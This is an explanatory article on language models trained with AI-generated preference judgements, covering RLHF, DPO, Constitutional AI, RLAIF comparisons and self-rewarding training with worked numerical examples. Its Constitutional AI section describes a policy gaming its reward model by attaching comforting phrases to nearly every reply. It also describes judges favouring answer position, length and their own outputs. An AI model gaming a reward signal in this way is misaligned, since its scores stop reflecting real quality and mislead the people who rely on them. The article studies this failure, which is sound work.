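# Language models that train on their own preference judgements: from RLAIF to self-rewarding, and where the method fails

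## What does it mean for a language model to learn from its own judgements?

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Before releasing such a model as an assistant, developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. At first people did the marking, and the procedure was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). From 2022 onwards developers also used language models to do the marking, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the same model wrote the responses, scored them, trained on the result and repeated the process.

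In that last arrangement, nobody outside the model corrects its judgements. Whether the model can improve this way depends on how much information each judgement carries and how training uses it.

### Sampling, imitation and comparison

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Because the draw is random, a single model can give different responses to the same prompt and so supply both responses in a pair to be compared.

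After its initial training on web text, a language model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted for the US president in 2006, the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and John McCain. In supervised fine-tuning, developers address this by training the model to imitate good responses. They collect prompts with such responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable.

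Training a model by imitation requires someone to write a good response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that there is rarely a single correct response when it comes to tone, safety or creativity, and that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates. Their example of a preference pair comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on 21 language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response. Training uses only the record of which response was chosen and which was rejected, and this doesn't show whether the name, the extra detail or the caution decided the choice.

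Classic RLHF has three steps. First, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference pairs and train another network, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score that agrees with those preferences. Third, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the third step.

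### Only the difference counts

Getting from marks to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It makes the probability that one response beats another a logistic function of the difference between their scores r:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

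Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores to make the marks in the data as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a preference pair doesn't show whether either response is good. Two excellent responses with scores of 9 and 8 produce the same 73% as two dreadful ones with scores of −4 and −5, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. In the statistical terms of Liu and colleagues, pairwise data can identify only reward differences.

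The usual practice also discards how much better one response is than the other. An annotator's ratings of 5 and 2 produce the same chosen-and-rejected label as ratings of 5 and 4. Meta kept some of this information in Llama 2 by including the margin in the reward model's loss, but dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale.

### The reference model and DPO

A reward model is an estimate from limited data, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint will find responses that score well for bad reasons. RLHF therefore maximises the score minus a penalty:

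$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety instead of letting the policy collapse onto a single high-scoring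 answer.

Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), reaches the same objective without a reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm. The objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Let ρ(y) stand for π(y | x) divided by π_ref(y | x), the factor by which the policy makes a response more probable than the reference model does. Solving for the score then gives

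$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both members of a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss in terms of the policy itself, for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

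$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_c) - \beta \log \rho(y_r)\big)$$

The first term inside the brackets measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen response above its probability under the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected response. Each term acts as a score, written r̂, that the policy implicitly gives the response. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected response's score.

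The gradient shows what one pair does to the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\Big]$$

Training steps against the gradient, so the term in square brackets makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit scores are zero and the weight is one half. Once the chosen response's implicit score is three points higher, the weight is down to 0.05 and the pair has little effect on training. If the rejected response's score is three points higher, the weight is 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

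These points build up slowly. With β at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a lead of one point means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are about 22,000 times higher than under the reference model. Over a response of 200 tokens, that is a shift of only about 5% per token. The weight depends only on how well the policy agrees with the mark, so a pair with the wrong winner is treated like any other and gets the most weight when the policy had ranked the two responses correctly.

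Each training step pushes the model to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, but often both probabilities fall. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between them, so the model can reduce it by lowering both, the rejected one faster. Lambert describes this as common in DPO. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the training data. How much harm this does in practice is not well known.

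### A language model as judge

A judge is a language model prompted to evaluate answers. One widely copied prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, presents a user's question and two answers labelled A and B. It instructs the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to explain itself briefly before giving a verdict of A, B or a tie. With earlier models, developers often skipped the explanation and checked whether "A" or "B" had the higher probability as the next token.

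Other judges score one response at a time. Yuan and colleagues use a prompt that builds a score out of five, point by point. A response earns the first point for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, the third for answering the basics usefully, the fourth for being a direct, comprehensive and well-organised answer in the manner of an AI assistant, and the fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. A higher-scoring response and a lower-scoring one then form a preference pair, which doesn't keep the scores.

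A judge can give the same response a different score on a second reading, so Yuan and colleagues sampled three scores and averaged them. When they had GPT-4 compare whole models, they presented each pair of answers in both orders and counted a tie if the verdicts disagreed. These measures reduce random error, but averaging can't correct a consistent preference for the wrong thing. Prompted judges need no training data of their own, but Lambert reports that they tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models.

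### Win rates and the length correction

Many of the results in this field also come from judges. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, uses a fixed set of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction, and a grader, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). The win rate is the average of those probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

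A model can inflate its raw win rate by writing longer answers. Dubois and colleagues changed only a line in the baseline model's prompt, and it won 22.9% of comparisons against its normal self when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the grader's judgements, with one term for the model, one for the difficulty of the instruction and one for the difference in length. The length term flattens out because extra words matter less as the difference grows. Setting it to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. On this measure, the concise prompt scored 41.9% and the detailed prompt 51.6%.

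After the correction for length, the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models that had been through preference training, because some of their apparent gain had come from longer answers. A version of Mistral trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while an older GPT-4 that gave shorter answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

Extra length can add information as well as padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into desirability (qualities such as correctness and consistency) and the amount of information in the response, and it attributes the effect of length to the second. Correcting for length may therefore also remove credit for some real merit.

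As a check, Dubois and colleagues compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. This is good evidence that the benchmark can sort strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence about a gap of a point or two between successive versions of one model, which studies of repeated training often have to measure.

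The grader is still a language model with its own biases. When Dubois and colleagues swapped graders, Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% under GPT-4, 28.2% under Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% under Mistral Large itself. The five models they compared ranked in the same order under all three graders, and Mistral Large placed two rivals above itself. Self-preference may not explain all of the gap in Mistral Large's win rate, because it also graded the other models generously.

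### Who writes and who marks

The training methods above work the same way wherever the marks come from, but who writes the responses and who marks them varies.

| Arrangement | Who writes | Who marks | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marking | The policy, sometimes other models | People | RLHF |
| Marking by a stronger model | The policy, other models or a mixture | A more capable model | RLAIF, AI feedback |
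| Marking by a model of the same kind | The policy | A separate model of similar ability | RLAIF |
| Marking by the policy itself | The policy | The policy in its current state | Self-rewarding |

Cost drives the move down the table from human to model preferences. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more, and one from a leading model at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human preferences have high noise and low bias, while model preferences have low noise and high bias. Training on more pairs reduces the effect of noise, but it also makes the model learn any bias more thoroughly.

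A stronger judge has knowledge that the policy lacks, so training on its judgements partly copies its abilities into the policy. A judge of the same kind as the policy can add only what the judging prompt contains or what the model recognises but fails to produce. When the policy judges itself, the judge also changes during training. Yuan and colleagues consider this the main attraction, because a frozen reward model cannot improve, but it also means the judge can get worse.

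Authors use the terms "RLAIF" and "self-rewarding" loosely. "RLAIF" comes from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to pick the better of two responses, but the term now covers almost any training on a model's judgements. In that broad sense self-rewarding is a kind of RLAIF, and Yuan and colleagues call their self-made pairs "AI Feedback Training" data. The "reinforcement learning" in the name is also used loosely, because many of these projects, including theirs, train with DPO. Some recent datasets are built without a judge. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took every chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, using the difference in size instead of a judgement to label the pairs.

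## How did the first RLAIF methods build preference pairs, and did they work?

Anthropic's first experiments with AI feedback grew out of a problem with its human feedback. Crowdworkers judging an earlier assistant, which had been trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, tended to reward replies that avoided sensitive subjects. When asked for the best career path for a woman, the assistant replied only that it was unable to respond. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a model that would engage with such questions and explain its objections to harmful ones. They kept human judgements for helpfulness but had a language model judge harmlessness, guided by a short list of written principles that they called a constitution.

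### Critique and revision

Bai and colleagues started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to get a model to behave badly. In one example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify what was harmful in its reply, and the model cites the invasion of privacy. When they ask it to rewrite the reply, the new version advises against the hacking.

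The model critiqued and revised each reply four times, each time using a pair of critique and revision instructions chosen at random from 16. The first revision removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, leaving them out made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses to keep it useful, and used it as the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

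### A multiple-choice question for each pair

In the second stage, the policy wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. Drawing both responses from the same model is convenient, but later critics object that they may share the same fault.

Another model, which Bai and colleagues call the feedback model, then compared the two responses. Its prompt contained a few worked examples, the conversation, one principle and the responses labelled (A) and (B), and ended with the words "The answer is:". This stage had its own 16 principles, and a program drew one at random for each comparison, so each principle was used in about 11,400 comparisons. Under one principle, the model was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Another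 principle cites Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as examples to follow, and under several others the model was to avoid choosing replies that sound preachy or accusatory.

The judge did not have to write anything. A program read off the probabilities it assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the continuation and rescaled them to add up to one:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

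This number is a soft label. It keeps the strength of the preference, which the usual chosen-and-rejected mark, or hard label, discards. Training a reward model on soft labels takes a small change to the usual loss, which now counts both outcomes in proportion to their probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores, r_A − r_B, equals log(p/(1−p)). That gap is 0.4 points for a label of 60%, 1.4 for 80% and 4.6 for 99%. With a hard label, p is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts it gave with 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

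The reward model was trained on these 182,831 AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human-labelled helpfulness comparisons. The remaining training was ordinary RLHF, using the same prompts and nearly a million more that a model had generated.

Although the paper describes this as self-improvement, a separate model judged the policy's responses. The judge was usually a pretrained language model without any assistant training, but in a variant where the judge reasoned before answering, it was the helpful RLHF model. Nothing the policy learned could change the judge's verdicts. Bai and colleagues collected the AI labels only once, before reinforcement learning began, and left repeated collection to future work. The method still relied on human judgement for the principles, the worked examples, the helpfulness labels and the training of the RLHF model that wrote the revisions.

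A fixed list of principles also leaves much of the decision to the judge. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied lists of principles that summarise existing preference data. They applied the same principles using a language model judge and a majority vote, and the two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. Bai and colleagues did not have to combine principles within a comparison, because each comparison used only one. Their reward model combined them afterwards, without an explicit rule.

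### What the crowdworkers preferred

Before training, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two responses. The models were right well over 90% of the time on 221 comparisons from earlier work, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms and evasive replies. On the combined set, large models were considerably more accurate when they reasoned step by step before answering. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was still less accurate than a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels, but the trend across model sizes suggested that larger models would match it.

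Crowdworkers tested the finished policy by conversing with two models at once and picking the better response at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons into Elo scores, a chess rating system in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. The policy trained on AI judgements was significantly more harmless than the RLHF policies and the revision-stage model it started from. It was also less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. Letting the judge reason before judging made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

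The comparison with human labels was not quite even, because the instructions to crowdworkers had changed. In this test, crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The human harmlessness labels used to train the comparison model were collected earlier, when crowdworkers were asked only for the more harmless response, an instruction that probably favoured evasion. That model's harmlessness score fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that growing evasiveness was the reason. On a separate measure, in which a model estimated how harmful each response was from 0 to 4, it kept improving throughout. The results support the claim that AI labels can train a harmless and less evasive assistant, but they don't isolate the effect of replacing people with a model, since the labelling standard changed at the same time.

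### Overtraining and overconfidence

With too much training, the policy became harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or attached the same comforting phrases to nearly every reply. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one version correctly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues call this an instance of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A warm phrase probably raised the reward model's score slightly whatever the question, so reinforcement learning led the policy to add one to nearly every reply.

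The researchers tried several fixes and judged them mostly by reading the results. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Drawing from 16 principles instead of using one throughout also seemed to help, and it made the reward model's scores more robust.

A second failure appeared when the judge reasoned before answering. Its reasoning usually ended by naming the better response, so the probability of that answer was close to 1 even in unclear cases. Policies trained on these poorly calibrated labels produced more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly and one of 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results.

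Under the score-gap formula, clamping reduces the target gap for a 99% verdict from 4.6 points to 0.4. Nearly all the original probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the clamped labels must have been exactly 40% or 60%. These labels kept the judge's choice but discarded its confidence, which was no longer informative. Clamping can't correct a wrong choice, but it limits how far that choice can pull the scores apart.

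According to Lambert, Constitutional AI is the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF, and Anthropic uses it for its Claude models. It seems to work less well with small models. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) reports a replication with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, in which harmlessness improved by 40% but helpfulness fell by 9%. The model also showed signs of collapse, which the paper attributes to fine-tuning on poor revisions. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes that the principles draw out values the model already absorbed from its pretraining text.

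### Human marks against AI marks

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which first appeared in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google ran the same training twice, changing only whether the preference labels came from humans or an AI. Bai and colleagues had mixed the two kinds of label and had not made this comparison. The study used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue and giving harmless ones. The policy was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the judge was the much bigger PaLM 2 Large.

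The labelling prompt introduced the task, sometimes gave a few worked examples, then presented the text with its two candidate responses and ended with a cue such as "Preferred Response=". The judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token gave a soft label. In the version that worked best for summaries, the introduction defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and the judge first explained which summary was better. A program then added the explanation to the prompt and read off the two probabilities.

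The order of the two summaries affected which one the judge chose. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, usually the first. Extra-Small did so in 56% of cases, nearly always choosing the second. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge chooses purely by position, for example giving a summary 90% when it comes second and 10% when it comes first, the average is 50%. That label trains the reward model to score the two summaries equally, so the comparison adds no information about which is better.

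The best prompts agreed with human annotators on 78% of the summary pairs, 69% of the helpfulness pairs and 72% of the harmlessness pairs. Human annotators agree with one another on about 73% to 77% of the summary pairs, but the 78% isn't directly comparable because Lee and colleagues kept only summary pairs on which the annotator was confident, and these are presumably easier. More elaborate prompting often lowered agreement. Eight worked examples cut agreement on summaries to 70%, and averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations cut it from 78% to as low as 73%. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging five explanations, so whether averaging helps seems to depend on the model and the task.

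Both arms of the experiment then followed the usual RLHF steps, one with human labels and the other with AI labels. Three human raters compared each set of responses, with no ties allowed. On the harmlessness task, raters instead judged each response on its own as harmless or harmful. The policies trained on preferences wrote longer answers, so Lee and colleagues also estimated the results at equal length, using a logistic regression similar to the one behind AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

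| Human ratings | As measured | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF against the supervised model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF against the supervised model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against the supervised model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF against the supervised model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against RLHF | 52% | 50% |
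| Harmless responses: supervised model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The supervised model in the table is the policy before any preference training. Training on AI marks improved on that baseline about as much as training on human marks did for summaries and helpful dialogue, and significantly more for harmlessness. Length accounts for more than half of the apparent gain on summaries, but it inflated the results of RLHF and RLAIF alike. On a fourth dataset, neither method produced a meaningful improvement once the researchers corrected for length. Training on both kinds of marks together was no better than training on human marks alone.

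Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF statistically as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with a model's estimate of it, so the result depends on how closely the estimate matches and how its bias affects later training. Lee and colleagues' results show that this match is hard to judge from reward model accuracy alone. For summaries, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with held-out human preferences 79% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74%, yet raters liked the resulting policies equally. In another test, a more detailed labelling prompt produced a less accurate reward model than a basic prompt did (74% against 78%), but raters preferred the policy trained using the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

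### A judge no bigger than the policy

With PaLM 2 Large as judge, part of the improvement may have come from training a weak model on a stronger model's judgements. Lee and colleagues tested this on the summarization task by using PaLM 2 Extra-Small as both policy and judge. The smaller judge agreed with human annotators on only 63% of pairs, but raters still preferred the trained policy to the supervised model 68% of the time, against 71% with the large judge. The difference was not statistically significant, and at equal length both figures were 59%.

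Averaging over order may partly explain why a judge with such a high error rate was nearly as useful. Many of the small judge's mistakes came from position and would have ended up as labels near 50%, which have little effect. Other errors may have been random enough to cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs. The model was still not strictly training on its own judgements, because the judge was a version of Extra-Small tuned to follow general instructions, while the policy was a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

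The strict case came with a method that dropped the reward model. A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, so it becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. In their alternative, direct RLAIF, the judge scores each new response during training. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, and a program averages all ten scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each:

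$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge divides its probability equally between 7 and 8, for example, the score is 7.5. The reward is this score rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time, and to those of the policy trained with the same small judge through a reward model 60% of the time. For summaries of equal length, these figures fell to 65% and 56%.

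For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. Raters preferred the trained policy to that checkpoint 66% of the time. No larger model supplied answers or scores, but people wrote the scoring prompt, and the researchers used another language model and their own reading to help choose the final version of the trained policy. The experiment covers only one task and a small model that had never been through reinforcement learning, where easy gains were most likely. The judge also stayed frozen while the policy changed. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method later updated the judge along with the policy.

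### Copying the judge's answers instead

By early 2024, many developers of open models were fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 and then training on preference pairs that GPT-4 had labelled. They credited the large gains from the second step to AI feedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that the second step also used a better model than the first. Fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4 might work just as well.

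To find out, they took about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained several base models in three ways:

- supervised training on GPT-3.5's answers to all the instructions
- supervised training on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions, followed by DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 as judge
- supervised training on GPT-4's answers to all the instructions

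Sharma and colleagues kept the supervised share in the second arm small because more supervised data added little and they wanted most of the instructions for AI feedback. Each preference pair had one response from the teacher, GPT-3.5, and one from the model in training. They found that this worked better than taking both from the model in training, so the test favoured AI feedback. They measured the results with an early version of AlpacaEval, whose baseline was an instruction-tuned GPT-3, and used the same judge and prompt as in training.

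AI feedback beat imitation of GPT-3.5, often by more than ten percentage points, with Llama 7B as the main exception. But imitation of GPT-4 matched or beat AI feedback for every base model. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. In an appendix to the later conference version, Sharma and colleagues report that, for Mistral 7B, DPO with GPT-4's marks gained 14.4 points over the model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, while imitating GPT-4 gained about 20. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most associated with classic RLHF, gained at most 3.4 points, though they had little computing power for tuning it.

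Sharma and colleagues then used GPT-4 both to write the teacher's answers and to judge the preference pairs. With this setup, AI feedback added little or nothing to supervised training on GPT-4's answers. They concluded that AI feedback helps when the judge is better than the teacher, and that much of the benefit earlier studies had credited to preference training came from this mismatch.

In a further test, Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% after training on pairs containing its own responses and 47.6% on pairs containing Mistral 7B's. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by only 2.6 percentage points, which suggests that Llama's lower results were mostly due to the base model.

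To explain why imitation could beat AI feedback, Sharma and colleagues built a toy problem with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitation brought the student close to the teacher's level. For AI feedback, they drew 500,000 pairs from the student, labelled them by the true quality of the answers, fitted a reward and computed the best policy for it. The student improved but stayed well below the teacher, because its samples contained almost no excellent answers to reinforce. The toy problem matches the usual setup, where the policy writes both responses. It fits their own main experiment less well, because half of the responses there came from the teacher.

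There is a simpler explanation for that experiment. When GPT-4 compares its own answer with a weaker model's, it probably picks its own most of the time, although Sharma and colleagues don't report how often. The pair then teaches the student to write more like GPT-4, which it could learn from GPT-4's answer alone. Collecting preferences also doesn't save compute in this setting. A model has to read the instruction and both responses to compare them, and Sharma and colleagues note that this can take more compute than producing an answer.

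The evaluation used no human raters and did not correct win rates for length, so models trained to imitate GPT-4's longer answers may have had an advantage. GPT-4 was also the grader, which could have favoured these models if it rates its own style more highly. The models trained on AI feedback had a similar advantage, however, because they trained directly on GPT-4's preferences.

The finding applies where a stronger model is available to copy. In self-rewarding training, the teacher, the judge and the student are the same model. Supervised training on the model's own unselected samples changes nothing on average, because it already produces those responses with the same frequencies, so only selection by the judge can change it. Lee and colleagues' 66% with an identical judge and policy suggests that a model can gain more than a little from marking its own answers, at least early in training.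 This could hold even if AI feedback needs a judge that is better than the teacher, because a single model may be better at recognising a good answer than at writing one.

Sharma and colleagues argued only that simply replacing people with a model in RLHF may be a poor use of that model. They expected AI feedback to do better with more varied responses and reliable judgements. Later work has also weakened the idea that the chosen response must come from a better writer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that preference training can improve a model even when the chosen response is weak, as long as the rejected one is weaker.

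## How does a self-rewarding model train itself?

As language models write better responses, people find those responses harder to rank, especially when they are long or need expert knowledge. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, gave this as their reason for looking beyond human marking. They made the policy its own judge, so that a round of training can improve both its responses and its scoring.

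The self-rewarding method takes its training loop from an earlier Meta project. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on human preference pairs. The trained model then wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new instructions, and a fixed reward model scored them. The researchers added the best and worst response to each instruction as a preference pair and trained again. This second pass raised the win rate against an instruction-tuned GPT-3 from 50.2% to 53.6%. They called the method iterative DPO.

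Xu and colleagues started every round from the same supervised model and kept the human pairs in the training data. Yuan and colleagues replaced the reward model with the policy, started each round from the model that the previous round produced, and trained it only on new pairs that it had written and judged. Any habit the model picks up in one round therefore affects both the responses and the scores in the next.

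### Two kinds of seed data

The base model, M0, is Llama 2 70B, which had no training as an assistant. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote and ranked the replies.

The first set has 3,200 instruction examples. Each consists of the opening turn of an English conversation and the reply that people ranked highest. In one example, the reply is a paragraph on when Cuba abolished slavery.

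The second set has 1,630 judging examples. Each contains the scoring prompt, a question and a response to it, followed by a short justification and a score out of five. Open Assistant supplies human rankings but no scores or justifications, so the researchers generated those with a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the instruction examples alone, which they call the supervised baseline. They had this model evaluate responses that people had already ranked, and kept an evaluation only if its scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking. Many evaluations gave a 4, so they also discarded some of these to make the scores more evenly distributed.

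In one judging example, a user asks "Who are you?" and the reply describes its writer as an enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant. The reply gets the point for relevance but none of the other four, so its score is 1.

Supervised fine-tuning on both sets turns M0 into M1. Later studies have reused this recipe, including *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025).

### One round

From M1 onwards, each round follows the same steps:

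1. The researchers take a batch of prompts that no earlier round has used.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt, sampling at random so that they differ.
3. The same model scores each response three times on the additive five-point scale, and a program averages the three scores.
4. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen response and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. If these two scores are equal, the program discards the prompt.
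5. DPO trains the current model on the resulting pairs, which produces the next model.

Training M1 on the 3,964 pairs it produced gave M2, and training M2 on the 6,942 pairs it produced gave M3. Yuan and colleagues count the supervised stage as the first of three iterations, so M3 had only two rounds of training on the model's own judgements.

The number of pairs grew because the researchers used more prompts, about 15,000 in the second round compared with 5,000 in the first. By those counts, about 79% of prompts yielded a pair in the first round, but only 46% did in the second. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the drop. It could have come from more ties between the best and worst scores, or from more evaluations in the wrong format.

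In step 3, the model acts as judge by writing a justification and then a score. Some later theory uses a simpler signal. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for example, analyses a loop in which a response's score is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy assigns to that response.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" and M1 writes four responses. The responses and scores here are invented.

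| Response | Three scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape off the hard wax, iron the cloth between sheets of paper, then wash it | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | Chosen |
| The same method in less detail | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | None |
| Scrape off the wax and wash the cloth | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | None |
| A description of different waxes, with a suggestion to try hot water | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 | Rejected |

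DPO now requires the probability of each response in the pair. Suppose the natural logarithm of M1's probability is −150 for the chosen response and −140 for the rejected one. M1 is then about 22,000 times more likely to generate the rejected response than the chosen one. This can happen because a response's probability depends on its length and exact wording as well as its content.

M1 is also the reference model, so at the start of the round both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Now suppose training raises the chosen response to −148 and lowers the rejected one to −143. The gap between them has widened by 5 in favour of the chosen response. With β at 0.1, the loss becomes

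$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3)\big) = -\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$$

The pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.38, so the pair still has a good deal of influence. The rejected response is still more probable than the chosen one, by a factor of about 148, down from about 22,000.

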